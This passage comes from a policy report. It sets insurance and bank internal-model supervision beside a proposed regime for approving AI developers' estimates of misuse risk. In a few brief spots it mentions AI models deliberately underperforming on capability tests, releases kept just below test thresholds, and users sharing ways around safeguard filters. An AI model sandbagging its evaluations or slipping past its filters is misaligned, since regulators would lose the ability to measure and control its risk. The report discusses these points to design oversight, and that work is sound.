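The add-on is part of the SCR, so a firm that fails to hold it has breached its capital requirement. The PRA requires the firm to make all reasonable efforts to fix the weakness and expects to remove the add-on once it has. But this insurer may need decades of data to settle the correlation. The PRA accepts that a safeguard may stay longer if only more data could fix the weakness, or if further modelling would add "spurious accuracy". Hymans Robertson expects the PRA to report in 2027 on how it has used safeguards,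 which should give the first public evidence on whether they work as a temporary measure.

### Who would review an AI developer's file

An insurance supervisor needs actuaries, while an AI regulator would need people who can test AI models, specialists who know why most attacks fail, and someone who can examine a probability model in detail. Some of them would need security clearance to read intelligence on would-be attackers.

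The reviewers would need access to the AI model with and without its safeguards, the code for the risk estimate, the raw trial results and each expert's answers. They should also be able to interview staff without managers present. An insurance supervisor can't cause a storm to test an insurer's model, but a regulator with this access could test a filter it doubts by hiring 20 people to try to get past it.

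A six-month review would be too long for every release, because AI abilities can change greatly in two months, as the results on the simulated network attack showed. Insurance offers a partial answer. The supervisor approves the model once, and the insurer then runs it on new data without needing approval for each year's SCR. An AI regulator could likewise spend six months reviewing a developer's method of estimating risk, and only a few weeks checking how the developer applied it to each release. This would work only while new AI models stayed within the range the method was built for.

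### A default for developers without approval

AI has no equivalent of insurance's standard formula to fall back on when a regulator refuses a developer's estimate. If refusal meant taking the developer's main product off the market, the regulator would be under enormous pressure to approve a bad estimate. An AI regime therefore needs a strict default that developers can tolerate.

Fixed limits triggered by capability could serve, provided the regulator runs the capability tests itself or supervises them. A simple version might look like this:

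| Result of capability tests | What the developer may do without an approved estimate |
| --- | --- |
| No serious help with any listed attack | Release the model freely and report incidents |
| Real help for novices | Offer it only as a hosted service, with prescribed filters and protection against theft |
| Real help for skilled attackers | Offer it only to vetted customers, under stronger security |
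| Tests too easy to show the model's limits | Follow the rules for the next level up |

A developer that wanted to do more than the default allows would have to get its risk estimate approved, much as an insurer applies to use an internal model because the standard formula requires too much capital. This works only if the default is cautious. If the default were looser than an honest estimate would justify, only developers with unusually safe products would apply, and the riskiest would stay on the default. Insurance supervisors can order an insurer whose risk the standard formula understates to develop a model, and an AI regulator would need a similar power to tighten the default for one developer.

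The default would also have errors, because capability is only a proxy for risk, and the default's limits would need frequent revision. A regulator could accept a rule this crude more easily as a fallback than as the only rule.

### What could take the place of an add-on

In an AI regime, the nearest thing to extra capital is a safety margin, which the regulator adds to the developer's estimate before comparing it with the limit. For example, the developer that estimated an average rise of 0.86 points assumed that a new filter removes half of the added uplift. If the regulator believes the filter removes only a quarter, it would put the rise at 1.27 points and add a margin of 0.41. The developer has only 0.14 points of room below the limit and can't buy more, so it would have to reduce the risk.

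The PRA's 10% and 15% boundaries wouldn't transfer either. The filter alone changes the estimate by 48%, and doubling the proportional increase in uplift raises the original average from 2.08 to 4.00 points, or 92%. On the PRA's scale, nearly every disputed assumption in an AI estimate would count as a significant flaw, and no developer would get approval. An AI regulator would have to accept much more uncertainty and compensate with a much larger safety margin, for instance by requiring estimates to be no more than a tenth of the limit. That requirement would be stricter than any insurer faces, but AI risk estimates are also much less reliable.

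The requirement safeguard is a better template because it limits what the firm does. Suppose the developer restricts release so that only some of the 20 yearly attempts can use the AI model, and the uplift for those attempts stays the same.

| Attempts with access | Average rise in percentage points | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2.08 | No |
| 10 | 1.07 | No |
| 9 | 0.96 | Yes |

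The regulator could approve the release on condition that vetting keeps out at least 11 of the 20 attackers. It would still have to verify the vetting, and the uplift might change because the attackers who get through may be the most capable ones. But the regulator can test a vetting system with fake customers in a week, whereas nobody can observe the average uplift across all attackers.

A condition on approval should address the specific weakness that reviewers found. If they doubt that the developer can prevent theft, stronger security has to come first, because restrictions on customers don't limit what a thief can do with a stolen copy. If they doubt the estimate of harm from people fine-tuning a downloaded copy, the obvious condition is to keep the model hosted instead of offering it for download.

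### What regulators can do now

No AI regulator yet has the PRA's combination of published criteria, deep access and power to refuse. The EU's AI Office comes closest on access. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model through its interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. A dangerous model could therefore be in use before the Office had finished evaluating it, and a recall wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

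The US government has acted faster and with less procedure. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October 2026, treats the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

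The June action proves that a government can stop a frontier model within days, but it doesn't give developers a standard to meet. An insurer that is refused approval gets written reasons and can work out what to change. Thirty days is also enough to run tests but not to examine a risk model from scratch.

Three proposals in Congress would each set up a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

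| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Role before release | Main difference from insurance approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | In force | No approval needed | Acts mostly after release |
| US voluntary framework | In operation | Access for up to 30 days | No public criteria, and export controls as the means of enforcement |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Not law | Government evaluations | No binding federal safety standards |
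| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Not law | Approval required | Approves the release of an AI model, not a method of estimating risk |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Can also require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

An approved risk estimate could inform the decision that the MONITOR Act would create, and the SAFE AI Act would give reviewers the access they need to check such an estimate. The evaluators' position inside companies resembles a supervisor's close contact with a large insurer. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and an authority might need all of that time even if it began hiring on the day the law passed.

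### Should developers model their own risk?

Touzet and colleagues describe a scheme in which regulators compare developers' audited risk estimates with a preset limit. They present it as one coherent option and leave open who should choose the auditors, who should write the standards and whether the results should be public.

Developers are best placed to do the modelling because they know their systems best, and a company required to produce an estimate may discover a risk in the process. A regulator with two dozen specialists couldn't build and update a separate model for every AI product. If it used a single model for all of them, one mistake would affect the whole industry, and every developer would learn which inputs to change just to improve its score.

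The objection is that developers also have the most to gain from a low figure. Insurance supervisors accept the same conflict of interest, but they can check an insurer's figure against those of many similar firms and against a standard formula. Touzet and colleagues also acknowledge that risk modelling may become less effective once nobody can properly evaluate AI models, because the tests are too easy or the models deliberately underperform on them.

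One of their own case studies, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, takes a stricter approach. To certify that a submarine is protected against flooding, it accepts only evidence from observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Probabilistic risk assessments don't qualify, though engineers do use probabilities to study new hazards such as lithium-ion batteries. The programme also separates the people responsible for design, for materials and for construction and testing, so that each can be checked independently. An AI regulator could similarly require verifiable evidence for the things a developer can test, such as its filters and its protection against theft, and use the probability estimate only to decide whether a release needs further restrictions.

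The division of work that Touzet and colleagues describe also has a weakness that insurance approval doesn't. If the regulator only compares the audited result with the limit, the auditor, rather than the regulator, decides whether to believe the estimate. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays would be under pressure to accept it. The PRA reads the insurer's validation report but makes its own judgement. An AI regulator should do the same, and should appoint the auditors or at least approve them.

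The regulator and the developers could divide the modelling between them. The regulator could set the inputs common to every developer, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success without AI, using intelligence that companies don't have. Each developer would estimate how much its own AI model and safeguards change those figures. Developers would then have fewer assumptions to choose in their own favour, and reviewers could concentrate on the ones that only the developer can supply. The regulator's inputs might also be wrong, which would affect every developer's estimates, so developers and outside experts should be able to challenge them.

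## Supervision after approval: model changes and drift

An approved internal model soon goes out of date. The insurer finds mistakes in it, buys better data and enters new markets, and the risks change even if nobody touches the model. A supervisor therefore has to control the changes an insurer makes and notice when the insurer should have changed something and didn't.

### Major and minor changes

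An insurer may change its approved model only under a written change policy, which classifies changes as major or minor. In the UK, the PRA's *Changes to an Internal Model or Internal Model Change Policy* requires the firm to get regulatory approval before it makes a major change. The firm applies through the same procedure as for the original model, and its board must approve the application. The firm can make minor changes without regulatory approval. It also needs regulatory approval to change the policy, because it could otherwise relabel a major change as minor. Only administrative edits to the policy, such as a new job title, are exempt.

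Guideline 6 of EIOPA's *Guidelines on the use of internal models* requires a firm's model change policy to cover changes in the firm's governance, in its compliance with the model requirements, in the suitability of the model's technical specification and in the firm's risks. Updating a parameter can count as a change. Adding a new risk or business unit falls outside the policy and always needs separate approval.

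Guideline 7 lets firms use the effect on the SCR as one sign of a major change, but not as the only one. In SS17/16, the PRA suggests several others:

| Type of trigger | What would make a change major |
| --- | --- |
| Quantitative | The total SCR moves by more than a set percentage |
| Quantitative | The capital for one risk, before any credit for diversification, moves by more than a set amount |
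| Quantitative | One risk's distribution moves too far at chosen percentiles |
| Qualitative | The firm fundamentally changes a method or a key expert judgement, whatever the effect on the SCR |
| Qualitative | The change needs sign-off at or above a certain level of seniority |

Most firms rely on the first trigger, which can miss a large change to a single risk. The earlier insurer had 1-in-200 losses of £300 million on underwriting and £400 million on investments, with a correlation of 0.5. If a model change cuts the underwriting figure by 10%, the insurer's SCR falls by only 4%, from £608 million to £584 million. A 5% threshold on the total would class this change as minor, while the same threshold on underwriting alone would class it as major. The PRA encourages firms to set separate thresholds for parts of the model that are very material, depend heavily on judgement or have known weaknesses.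 It also suggests testing the thresholds on past changes.

### When small changes add up

Under Guideline 8, firms report minor changes at least quarterly, along with their approximate cumulative effect on the approved model. A combination of minor changes can count as a major change, which needs prior approval under rules the European Commission adopted in 2015.

Suppose a UK insurer has an approved SCR of £500 million and a threshold of 5%, or £25 million, for both single and combined changes. It makes four changes in a year:

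| Change | Effect on SCR | Net total | Total ignoring signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer data on motor claims | −£9 million | −£9 million | £9 million |
| More severe storm assumptions | +£7 million | −£2 million | £16 million |
| Lower correlation between two lines of business | −£8 million | −£10 million | £24 million |
| More credit for reinsurance | −£6 million | −£16 million | £30 million |

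No single change exceeds 2% of the SCR, and the net effect is 3.2%. But the PRA suggests adding absolute values unless the firm can show why two changes should offset each other. Counted this way, the fourth change takes the total to 6%, so the firm must apply for approval before making it. The absolute total is a better measure of how far the firm has moved from the model that reviewers examined, because large errors in different places can cancel out in the net figure.

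EIOPA measures the combined changes against the last model the supervisor approved, unless the supervisor agrees otherwise, while the PRA accepts a count that restarts every year. A firm that cut its SCR by 4% a year would never cross the 5% threshold under an annual restart, but after five years its SCR would be 18% lower. Under EIOPA's rule, it would cross the threshold in the second year. The PRA would probably notice the trend in other reports, but the change policy alone wouldn't stop it.

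Firms must also keep a record of their changes. Article 246 of the Delegated Regulation, which appears in Better Regulation's *Changes to the internal model* (2015), requires them to compare the model's results before and after any change with a material effect. Both sets of results must use the same valuation date, so that shifts in markets or in the firm's business don't obscure the effect of the change.

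UK rules make it easier for an insurer to raise its modelled capital requirement than to lower it. A firm that finds a weakness in its model can add a temporary upward adjustment, following procedures that its change policy must set out. Insurers asked for downward adjustments too, for example when they sign a reinsurance contract just before the year end and the model doesn't yet reflect it. The PRA's *Review of Solvency II* (2024) accepted these only in rare cases. A firm normally has to take the change through its full governance process before it can use the lower SCR. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to new safeguards, so that a developer could add one at any time but count the reduction in risk only after an independent test.

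### Continuing review in the UK

Since the 2024 reform, the PRA has monitored approved models through the Internal Model Ongoing Review. This includes an annual analysis of change, in which the firm explains, with evidence, why its SCR differs from the previous year's. Firms began submitting this analysis with their results for the end of 2025.

Suppose an insurer's SCR rises from £500 million to £520 million. Business growth added £45 million, interest rate movements subtracted £5 million, changes to the model subtracted £24 million, and the remaining £4 million increase is unexplained. The two totals alone would not show that the firm's changes to its model had offset more than half the effect of its growth. The firm must also account for the unexplained £4 million and any change in its credit for diversification.

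The analysis should also help the PRA ask questions sooner. According to Actuarial Post's *What does Solvency UK mean for GI Internal Models*, the PRA used to raise questions about annual results so late that the supporting analysis could be six months old.

The firm must also attest each year that its model meets the requirements and the 1-in-200 standard. When one insurer asked whether this was necessary, the PRA replied that firms already had to check these things. For banks, the PRA's *Annual SMF attestation of market risk internal models* (2023) places the duty on an individual senior manager, whom the bank has agreed with the PRA and who attests in writing. The PRA wouldn't expect more than two people to cover all of a bank's market risk models. Having to sign gives the manager a strong reason to ask for evidence about the model, though the signature itself adds none.

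### How supervisors look for drift

The PRA defines model drift as the risk that an internal model's capital requirements come to reflect the firm's risks less well over time. A firm can cause drift even if every change it makes is justified. In 2016, an article on the legal news site JD Supra described the PRA's concern that firms would concentrate on the parts of their models that were too cautious. Suppose a model has ten parts whose capital requirements add up to £500 million. Five are £5 million too high and five are £5 million too low, so the total is right. If the firm corrects only the five that are too high, its SCR falls to £475 million, which is £25 million too low. A supervisor should therefore ask which known faults the firm has left alone, as well as whether its changes were sound.

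SS15/16 describes how the PRA compares an internal model's SCR with simpler measures, including the standard formula, premiums and the firm's best estimate of its liabilities. Insurers with material general insurance business must report a standard formula result for that business every year. A senior manager must approve the figure, but it doesn't need an external audit.

| Invented insurer | 2023 | 2026 |
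| --- | --- | --- |
| SCR from the internal model | £400 million | £410 million |
| SCR from the standard formula | £500 million | £600 million |
| First as a share of the second | 80% | 68% |

The falling ratio doesn't prove drift, because the insurer may have bought reinsurance that the formula gives too little credit for, or its model may have missed the risk in its new business. But the PRA can now ask the insurer why the ratio fell. It can also calculate the ratio for the whole industry, which would reveal a general decline that comparisons between firms would miss.

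The PRA also collects selected percentiles of each model's distributions every year, along with information such as correlations. These figures can show which part of a model has changed when the total hasn't.

Simple measures, such as the SCR as a share of premiums, can mislead when prices fall. If an insurer charges 10% less for the same cover, its premiums fall but its expected claims stay the same. The ratio then rises, so the model appears more cautious just as the business becomes less profitable. The standard formula has a similar flaw, because its charge for general insurance depends partly on premium volume.

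### The PRA's warning of January 2026

The PRA included falling prices among its concerns in a letter to insurers' chief executives on 15 January 2026. Truran and Khan (2026), in *Insurance Supervision*, warned that some firms' models assumed better underwriting results than the firms' records supported. Those firms' SCRs could therefore be too low, and this risk was growing as the market weakened.

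The SCR measures a fall in own funds, so expected profit reduces it. Suppose an insurer expects an underwriting profit of £70 million, and its 1-in-200 result is £300 million worse than that, a loss of £230 million. If its record suggests a profit of only £10 million, the loss is £290 million. The optimistic assumption makes the requirement 21% too low, even if the model describes storms and other disasters perfectly.

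Truran and Khan expect boards to challenge these assumptions. The PRA planned to spend more time in 2026 with the firms that had the largest gaps between assumed and actual profit. If those firms couldn't justify their assumptions, partly by reference to past results, the PRA would consider using any of its powers. The letter doesn't say how many firms were involved or how much capital was missing. The PRA had raised the concern in previous letters, so warnings alone had not solved the problem.

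The PRA is questioning an ordinary assumption, one that firms can check against their own accounts every year. If such an assumption can stay too optimistic in approved models, an AI regulator shouldn't expect to find errors in an uplift estimate without looking for them.

### When a model stops complying

Under the rulebook's *Solvency Capital Requirement* part, a firm whose model no longer meets the requirements must, without delay, either give the PRA a plan to restore compliance within a reasonable time or demonstrate that the effect is immaterial. The PRA can also ask for a plan to remove the faulty parts from the model's scope. In some circumstances it can revoke the permission, after which the firm must use the standard formula. The PRA therefore expects every firm to remain able to calculate it.

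An AI developer has no capital buffer to protect people while it works on such a plan. If new evidence raises its risk estimate above the limit, the developer should restrict access before correcting the estimate.

### The AI system and the model of its risk

Selling more storm cover changes an insurer's business, while lowering a correlation in its risk model changes the model. The insurer can sell the extra cover without model approval as long as the model can measure the added risk. Similarly, an AI developer changes its system when it adds a filter or trains a new base model, the model on which it builds its products. It changes its risk model when it appoints new experts or assumes fewer attackers.

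A regulator needs to see the two effects separately. In the running example, the limit on the average rise is one percentage point. Suppose a new AI model increases the median uplift from 1.2 to 1.25, while the relative spread in the proportional increase stays the same. At the same time, the developer lowers the number of attacks it assumes per year from 20 to 16.

| AI system | Method of estimating risk | Average rise in percentage points |
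| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 0.86 |
| New | Old | 1.06 |
| New | New | 0.86 |

The new system breaches the limit under the old method, which the regulator approved, even though the developer could truthfully report that its estimate hasn't changed. The developer should therefore have to run every new system through the old method first, just as insurers compare results at the same valuation date. If the regulator adds the absolute values of the two changes, they count as 0.4 points instead of zero.

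### What should count as a major change for AI

A regulator could start with these triggers:

| Change | Treat it as major if |
| --- | --- |
| New base model | Always, unless its test results fall within a range the regulator has already approved |
| More autonomy or tools | The system can work much longer without human approval, or can newly run code, spend money or control laboratory equipment |
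| Weaker safeguards | The developer removes or loosens a control that the estimate relies on, admits less carefully vetted customers or lets people download the model |
| New evidence of misuse | Investigators confirm that the system helped in a serious attack, or trial results fall outside the experts' ranges |
| New method of estimating risk | The developer changes a key judgement or the way it combines expert answers, whatever the effect |
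| Any other change | The estimate moves by more than a tenth of the limit |

The developer should keep a running total of smaller changes since the last approval, rather than resetting it each year. A hosted AI service can change many times in a year, and several additions that look harmless can be dangerous together. For example, web browsing, a longer memory and permission to run code might each have little effect on a test of attack planning, but a system with all three could carry out much more of an attack.

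Unlike with the other triggers, the developer doesn't choose when new evidence appears, so prior approval makes no sense. The rule should instead require the developer to tell the regulator and recalculate the estimate within a few days.

AI risk can also drift while the system stays the same. Users share ways around its safeguards, and outsiders write software that gets more out of it. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests in January and 97% in June, it still looks effective, but three times as many get through. Capability tests wouldn't reveal this, because the AI model's abilities haven't changed. The regulator would have to attack the safeguards every month, repeating some requests for comparison and adding new ones that the developer can't have prepared for.

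A senior manager could attest that every control that the risk estimate relies on is working, that staff have tested each one since the last attestation, and that the regulator knows about every change. This would be more useful than a general statement that the risk is acceptable. For a hosted AI model, the manager should attest at least quarterly, because with an annual attestation a broken filter could go unnoticed for almost a year.

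### Approval time and release speed

A major change to an insurer's model goes through the same process as a new application. UK law no longer limits that process to six months. The PRA says it intends to decide within six months of receiving a complete application and will make reasonable efforts to do so. It strengthened this wording after some insurers worried that decisions would take longer, but it declined to give a timetable for each stage.

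Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that rate, a developer would release about 15 models in six months. If each needed a six-month review, the regulator would have about 15 reviews open at once for that developer alone, and by the time it approved a model, the developer would have about 15 newer ones.

This mismatch is partly a choice. Developers release quickly in part because their competitors do, and a rule that applied to all of them would slow them all down. A legislature could reasonably decide that the most dangerous models should wait six months. The same wait would be harder to justify for a small update, especially one that fixes a security fault.

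A supervisor could save time by approving the developer's method once, as with insurers, and then spending perhaps two weeks checking how the developer applied it to each new model. But when an AI model solves nearly every task in a test, the test no longer provides a useful input to the method, and a quick check that the developer followed the method correctly would miss this problem.

Pre-agreed limits on change deal with part of that problem. The regulator could allow releases without a full review as long as test scores stay below stated levels, the system gains no new kinds of tools, the filter performs at least as well as before, and the estimate stays below half the limit. This is a change policy with most of the thresholds applied to the AI system instead of the risk model. Developers would know in advance which releases could skip the full review. They would also have a reason to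 keep their scores just below the stated levels, perhaps by testing the model badly, so the regulator should run some of the tests itself.

If 12 of the 15 releases stayed within the limits and took two weeks each to check, the regulator would have about one quick check and three full reviews under way at any time. The regulator could manage that workload for one developer, as long as most releases are modest improvements.

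For the other three, the developer could ask for a provisional release to a small group of vetted customers while the review continued. The PRA's requirement safeguards can similarly limit an insurer's investment in a new type of asset until its model can handle the risk properly. Insurers complained that such limits could hold back investment. The PRA answered that a large exposure would be dangerous while the model didn't reflect the risk, and unfair to competitors that had paid to build one that did.

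Provisional release has two weaknesses for AI. Vetted customers are unlikely to include many attackers, so months of trouble-free use by them would be little evidence of what would happen after a wider release. The developer must also be able to withdraw the model, which rules out letting anyone download it.

The three approaches work best together. A regulator could take six months to approve a developer's method and its limits on change, then allow quick releases within those limits. It could permit only provisional access to hosted models that exceed the limits. A downloadable model that exceeded them would have to wait for full review, because the regulator couldn't reverse a mistaken release.

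## Whether approved models have understated risk

Supervisors have let banks use their own models to calculate some of their capital requirements since the late 1990s, and insurers have done so under Solvency II since 2016. Researchers can therefore check whether firms understate risk even when a supervisor approves and monitors their models. The evidence suggests that banks do, but the evidence on insurers is thinner and mixed.

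### Insurers with identical portfolios

One insurer's SCR can be lower than another's because the insurer takes less risk or because its model produces a lower figure for the same risk. To isolate the second cause, EIOPA gives insurers the same imaginary investments each year and compares their models' results. EIOPA's *YE2022 Comparative Study on Market and Credit Risk Modelling* (2024) covered 20 insurers from seven countries, which held nearly all the euro investments of insurers with approved models for these risks. The insurers ran their models on imaginary bonds, shares and property, and on 11 simplified balance sheets combining such assets with liabilities. Own funds equalled about 13% of the assets on each balance sheet.

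EIOPA ranked the insurers by the 1-in-200 loss their models gave for each balance sheet. Depending on the balance sheet, the gap between the insurers a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking was 3.8% to 9.7% of assets. For an imaginary insurer with €100 billion in assets and €13 billion in own funds, two ordinary approved models could therefore differ by €3.8 billion or more. The models' results were mostly similar for German and French government bonds, varied more for Italian and Spanish ones, and varied widely for risky corporate bonds.

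EIOPA found no sign that internal models were systematically more lenient than the standard formula. On most of the balance sheets, the formula's figure was near or below the lower quartile of the models' figures. EIOPA attributed some of the spread among models to features that supervisors already knew about, and it warned against using the results as calibration targets. Two years later, EIOPA (2026) still reported "moderate to significant dispersion" among 22 insurers. These studies cover investments and leave out most of what determines an insurer's full SCR, so they can't show whether any firm holds too little capital.

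### Insurers' models of their own claims

EIOPA's *Non-Life Underwriting Risk Comparative Study in Internal Models* (2024) compared general insurance models on each firm's actual business, covering 75 insurers in 31 groups from 2016 to 2020. It divided each capital requirement by the related premiums or reserves so that large and small firms were comparable. Premium risk concerns claims on current and future business, and reserve risk concerns claims that have already happened but the insurer hasn't finished paying.

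| Line of business | Premium risk: median model | Premium risk: formula | Reserve risk: median model | Reserve risk: formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor liability | 20.1% | 30% | 17.4% | 27% |
| Other motor | 13.2% | 24% | 33.0% | 24% |
| Fire and property | 19.8% | 24% | 31.6% | 30% |
| General liability | 29.6% | 42% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Credit and suretyship | 72.4% | 36% | 70.9% | 57% |

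The median model gave a lower figure than the formula in six of the ten comparisons and a higher figure in the other four. The formula's motor figures for premium risk omit a 20% reduction that it allows for some reinsurance, but they would exceed the models' figures even with it. The models gave lower figures mainly because they assume that claims vary less from year to year than the formula does. That assumption could be correct for these insurers, most of which are large, or it could be optimistic, and this kind of comparison can't show which.

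EIOPA found that one cause of unusually low figures was that some models subtracted the profit the insurer expected on future business, while others, like the standard formula, did not. Two insurers expected so much profit that their capital requirement for premium risk was negative. When EIOPA removed expected profit from every model, the negative figures disappeared and the results became more alike. The PRA's 2026 warning about optimistic underwriting assumptions concerned the same weakness. According to EIOPA (2024), national supervisors followed up with the outliers, and some insurers have already changed their models.

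The study found no general drift towards lower capital requirements over the five years. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that some models were already too lenient when the supervisor approved them.

Firms also choose whether to model a risk themselves. Grochola and Schlütter (2023), in *Discretionary Decisions in Capital Requirements under Solvency II*, examined 49 listed insurers and found that internal models were more common among large and financially strong firms. Insurers were also more likely to model interest rate risk themselves if they had little exposure to it. A low modelled figure may therefore be correct for the firms that chose to model the risk, but it would be a poor guide to the risk at other firms.

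Comparisons with later losses are rare and hard to interpret. If changes in own funds follow a lognormal distribution, the quarterly accounts of one large German insurer from 2016 to 2022 imply a 1-in-200 loss of about a third of its SCR. The same calculation using its share price volatility gives a loss 12% above its SCR. Seven years of data are not enough to determine which estimate is more accurate.

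### Banks' estimates against actual defaults

Loans default often enough for researchers to test banks' estimates of default risk directly. A bank's capital requirement is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. In 2004 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced rules that let approved banks derive these weights from their own estimates. The most important estimate is the probability that the borrower will default within a year.

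Germany adopted these rules in 2007, and banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages. For a time, the same bank could have two loans to the same company, one with a capital charge based on the bank's own estimate and the other with a charge set by the standard rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used loan records from the German central bank to compare the two kinds of loan. A company's probability of default shouldn't depend on which rule applies to its loan. Yet banks reported lower probabilities where their own estimates determined the charge, and those loans defaulted more often.

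In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that actual default rates exceeded banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank reported a default probability of 1%, the true rate would have been 1.5% to 2%. The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the understatement. In the final version, they also report that banks understated risk more when they gained more from doing so.

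The financial crisis began soon after the reform and would have pushed defaults above almost any forecast made in 2007. But it can't explain why the same bank rated the same company differently under two rules. A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes from one country in the first years of a new regime, before supervisors had much experience with the models.

### Different banks, same loan

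Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared different banks' estimates of the same borrower's default probability. They could do this because several banks often share one large loan, and US supervisors collect each bank's estimate. The data covered 15 very large banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Because the banks sharing a loan were lending to the same borrower at the same time, differences in borrower risk couldn't explain why their estimates differed.

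Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. Estimates from weakly and strongly capitalised banks differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third. The link between capital and estimates remained when each bank was compared with itself over time, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because weak banks have more optimistic managers. The link was also stronger for large loans, where a low estimate reduces required capital by more, and for private companies, about which outsiders know less.

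Weak banks' risk estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged. A bank that sincerely believed its optimistic estimates would presumably charge lower rates to the borrowers it considered safe. If a bank's reported estimates are only weakly related to its rates, it probably uses other information to set those rates.

This study has its own weaknesses. It compared each bank with the median of the others, so it would miss an error that all the banks shared. Some banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet determine their capital requirements.

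### Understatement, disagreement or real differences

In 2013 the Basel Committee compared banks' risk weights around the world and attributed up to three-quarters of the variation to differences in what the banks owned, which is a legitimate reason for risk weights to differ. It then asked 32 large banks to rate many of the same borrowers. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. If each bank had started with a capital ratio of 10% and replaced its own figures with the median, most banks' ratios would have moved by less than one percentage point, but a few by as much as two.

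Honest disagreement explains some of the rest. A Federal Reserve study of nine banks found large differences in default probabilities for the same loans, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) found that lenders disagreed more about large loans, and linked the disagreement to differences in credit models as well as to incentives and private information. It also found that loans carried higher interest rates when lenders disagreed more about them for these reasons.

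Neither explanation accounts for risk estimates that fall when a bank is short of capital, or that depend on which rule applies to the loan. Deliberate, or at least motivated, understatement best explains those patterns in banks' credit models. A modelling team can understate risk without falsifying a number if it tries six reasonable methods, keeps the one its managers like and sincerely defends it to the supervisor.

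The insurance evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the banking evidence. It shows wide disagreement and at least one generous assumption, but nobody has tested insurers' estimates the way Behn and colleagues tested banks'. Testing estimates of a 1-in-200 loss that way would take a very long time.

### Why banks lost their models of operational risk

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failures of people, processes or systems, or from outside events. Examples include rogue trading, large frauds, cyberattacks and ruinous lawsuits. From the mid-2000s, a bank could get approval to use its own model to estimate the operational loss it would exceed in only one year out of 1,000. The model had to combine the bank's own loss records, losses at other banks, scenarios written by experts and an assessment of the bank's controls. These models come closer to an AI risk estimate than any others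 that financial supervisors have approved, because their results depended largely on rare events and expert scenarios.

The Basel Committee proposed abolishing this approach in 2016 and did so in its final standards of December 2017. It said that the approach was too complex and that banks' methods differed too much to compare their results, which had damaged confidence in capital ratios. It didn't claim to have proved that the estimates were too low, and no bank's loss records could have settled the question at a 1-in-1,000 standard.

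A formula based on the bank's income and past losses took the models' place:

capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (15L/B)^0.8)

Here B is an amount that rises with the bank's income, and L is its average annual operational loss over ten years. If B is €270 million and L is €18 million, 15L equals B, the logarithm is 1 and the requirement is €270 million. If the bank's losses double to €36 million a year, the requirement rises by 24%, to €335 million. The calculation no longer uses experts' scenarios. Countries may also fix the logarithm at 1, which makes the requirement depend on income alone. The EU and the UK have both done this.

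Solvency II still lets insurers model operational risk, so regulators have reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of estimate. Allowing such estimates is easier to defend for insurers, because operational risk is usually a modest part of their SCR. An AI developer's estimate of the risk of a catastrophic attack would be almost entirely of this kind.

### A floor under banks' own models

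For credit risk, the Basel Committee kept own models but limited how much capital they could save. Let M be a bank's total risk-weighted assets with its own models, and S the total under the standard rules. The bank must use whichever is larger:

max(M, 0.725 × S)

Under the Basel Committee's output floor, a bank must use at least 72.5% of its standardised risk-weighted assets when calculating its capital requirement. If its own models give €60 billion and the standardised approach gives €100 billion, it has to use €72.5 billion, which increases its capital requirement by 21%. The Committee wanted to reduce excessive variation between banks and make their capital ratios easier to compare. The 72.5% figure was a compromise between countries that wanted a stricter floor and countries whose banks relied heavily on models.

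The floor applies to the total, so a bank can still understate the risk of some loans if its other estimates are cautious. The floor also has no effect on a bank whose modelled total is above it, however poor the bank's models are.

| | Own models for operational risk | 72.5% output floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Ended in January 2025 | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030, with some relief after that |
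| UK | End in January 2027 | Starts at 60% in January 2027 and reaches 72.5% in 2030 |
| US | Still in use at the largest banks, with replacement rules at the proposal stage in mid-2026 | Not adopted, but a 2010 law already makes large banks meet the standard requirements as well as the modelled ones |

Nine years after the Committee finished its standards, neither change is fully in force in all three places. Regulators have repeatedly delayed them for fear that their own banks would lose business to competitors abroad. AI regulators would face the same pressure.

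Banks can still use their own models for market risk, under stricter conditions. Bank of England's *CP9/26* (2026), a PRA consultation, describes a test of whether a risk has enough data to be included in the model. A bank normally needs at least 24 real prices over the past year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four, or at least 100 prices in total. Otherwise it must hold capital for that risk outside the model. The PRA has proposed relaxing the test for some risks because the test excluded more of them than expected.

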